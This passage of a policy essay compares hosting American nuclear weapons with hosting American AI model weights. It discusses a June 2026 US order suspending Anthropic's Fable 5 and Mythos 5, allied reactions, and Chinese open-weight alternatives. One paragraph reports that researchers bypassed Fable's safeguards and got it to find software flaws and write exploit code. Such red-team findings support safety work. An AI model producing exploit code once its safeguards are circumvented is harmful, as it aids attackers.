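The benefits of hosting weights are more ordinary and arrive sooner. The host gets faster answers, local control of sensitive data, and business for its own companies. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) gives the example of Honduras, where the Californian company MeetKai installed its system through the state telephone company. CNAS advises the US government to favour export proposals that include local partners, because foreign governments want to take part in AI, not just buy it.

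| | Host of American bombs | Host of American weights |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | A mutual defence treaty | None from hosting itself |
| Daily benefit | Very little | A working service, investment and local business |
| Voice in decisions | The Nuclear Planning Group and private agreements | No standing forum |
| What it gives up | A national arsenal | Land, power and some independence, but not the right to build its own model |
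| Other suppliers | Possibly France | Open-weight and Chinese models |

Hosting nuclear weapons or model weights can make a country a target. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centers and disrupted banking and payments in the United Arab Emirates. According to CNAS, the Emirates' rules on keeping data in the country limited the use of backups abroad. Some of the harm therefore came from the local control that hosts usually want.

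The Emirates cooperate closely with American forces but, unlike NATO's hosts, have no mutual defence treaty with the United States. If an American company stops serving Belgium, Belgium still has the alliance and many other reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. A commercial host such as the Emirates has fewer reasons, so its supplier can be less sure that it will behave well in a crisis.

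### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that used it to find and repair software flaws. The European Union had just negotiated access to Mythos after weeks of talks.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company protested the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in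 *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order denied foreigners a skill they could already get elsewhere. The government may still have worried that the same method would expose more of Mythos's capabilities, but Anthropic said the letter gave no details.

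Reactions were mostly hostile. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called the order "cartoonish" and noted that the same administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising Mythos as dangerous.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American users. They included more than 100 companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though it also caused more refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Foreign organisations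 still had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

The American government did all this by giving an order to Anthropic, the San Francisco company that controlled the service. It had no custody of anything abroad and no soldiers in data centers, and it did not need to recover any files. Hosting the model abroad would not have protected users either, because the order applied to people rather than places. German users would still have lost Fable if Anthropic had been running it on its own servers in Frankfurt.

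This kind of control has two limits. It cut off Americans' access to the models along with foreigners', whereas the United States can withhold one ally's bombs and leave the rest ready. It also worked only because Anthropic still controlled the models, and it would not have stopped a host with its own readable copy of the weights.

### How allies replied

G7 leaders met in France days later. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported talks on exempting a limited number of "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reported that President Macron led discussions with the other leaders and the heads of AI companies. The leaders' joint statement promised closer coordination on advanced AI, but the exemption scheme was still under discussion.

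Access still depended on case-by-case decisions in Washington. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable before its release, but in September the White House wanted American officials to review new models before the institute saw them (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). By October it had dropped the demand, according to a newspaper report cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). If one of America's closest allies could not rely on the terms of its access, a commercial partner would be unwise to rely on them.

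Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official, told the news site Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed" (*Trump puts allies on notice*). Allies wanted something similar from NATO in the 1960s. NATO has not given them such a role in setting AI standards. Before its July summit in Ankara, an official expected the closing statement to mention AI only briefly, according to The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit*. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over AI export controls before they do damage.

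A group for AI modeled on NATO's Nuclear Planning Group would be useful even without a veto. It could agree on what justifies cutting off access, how much notice users get and which older model they can fall back on. But it might face its first dispute within months, whereas the Nuclear Planning Group had decades to work out its procedures and has never had to approve a strike.

Other governments took the order as a reason to build their own models. The European Union said it showed the need for "technological sovereignty", and Canada's prime minister warned against relying on a few American companies. In Britain, a group of firms including BAE Systems announced plans for what RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* calls the country's first fully sovereign frontier model. Funding is the main difficulty. Semafor reported that France's leading AI company, Mistral, was seeking funds at a valuation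 of about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's.

Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026), in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, suggested a cheaper course a month before the order. They borrow the idea of nuclear latency, in which a country such as Japan has no bomb but has the plutonium, industry and expertise to make one fairly quickly. They argue that Europe should likewise be able to produce a "good enough" model in a crisis without trying to match the best models in peacetime.

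The plan would begin with a group of willing countries, each with a strong public laboratory or company. They would keep adapting open-weight models, share computers and data, train specialists, and practise switching government services from one model to another. They would also agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as a sudden export ban.

Practice in switching models is probably the most valuable part. A cut-off like June's would be over before anyone could train a large new model, but a ministry that had rehearsed could move to an open-weight one within days. That model would be weaker, and the ministry would still need chips, which are mostly American-designed. Even so, being able to leave gives the host more bargaining power, and a supplier that knows the host can leave may hesitate to cut it off.

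### Open and Chinese substitutes

A host country that loses faith in American model weights can come close to replacing them by downloading others, which a NATO host cannot do with American bombs. On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released a new open-weight model, GLM-5.2. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published one built on Qwen, a Chinese model family. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, call such releases a direct response. The order may have influenced their timing and advertising, but models of this kind take more than a day or two to train, so they must have been nearly ready when it was issued.

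Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among its top models in 2026. But OpenRouter's users are the people most willing to switch models, and the figure excludes large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) sensibly urge policymakers to study how people use these models in practice.

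Chinese models also carry political risks. On 16 October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying abroad any model that contains restricted technology, but exempts access through an API or app and technology that is already public. Days later, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for open release and overseas licensing.

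The Chinese draft is in a sense the reverse of the American order, which barred foreigners from using the models at all. Beijing would let foreigners use a model on Chinese servers but restrict sending them the model itself. Cheung and Wang (2026) had already predicted in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China would release basic models freely, review advanced ones and keep the most sensitive at home. A host that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep running it, but may not get the next one. An article in Lawfare also warns that the model is of little use without surrounding equipment and services, which tend to come from China too. A country that leaves one foreign supplier could therefore become dependent on another.

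### Does tight control keep the lead or drive hosts away?

Supporters of tight control can point to American limits on chip sales to China. AsiaOne reports that these limits have so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies are finding ways around them. Cheung and Wang cite leading Chinese founders who say their country is about two years behind because it lacks computing power. Restricting a model like Mythos to selected defenders may also give them time to repair flaws before attackers find them. Tighter checks on customers should hinder distillation.

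Allies have also continued to cooperate with the United States on AI. The European Union and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in late June, while the order was still in force. A manager at the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". For now, the best American models are good enough that many customers will tolerate a lot to use them.

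Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that chip controls pushed China to build cheaper, open models and give them away, and that the gap has narrowed. They think governments learn from each sudden cut-off that depending on American AI is a risk. They also say that up to 70 per cent of the technical staff at leading American laboratories are foreign-born. Some of those employees will have become citizens, but an order that stops many of a company's engineers from using its own model could weaken the lead it is meant to protect. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) adds that shutting out allied safety institutes weakens the cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis.

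The evidence from chips supports only part of the case for tight control. Withholding chips from China slows its research, but withholding a finished model from a British bank does not slow China unless the bank would have leaked it. Keeping the weights from a rival protects the lead much more directly. A supplier can guard the weights very strictly and still offer allies dependable access to the service.

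Host countries seem to object most to not knowing when they might lose access. NATO's hosts have lived for decades with tighter control than any AI customer faces, but they knew the terms when they accepted the bombs. In June 2026, Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models within hours of an order that the government had not published, and the Commerce Department can issue another.
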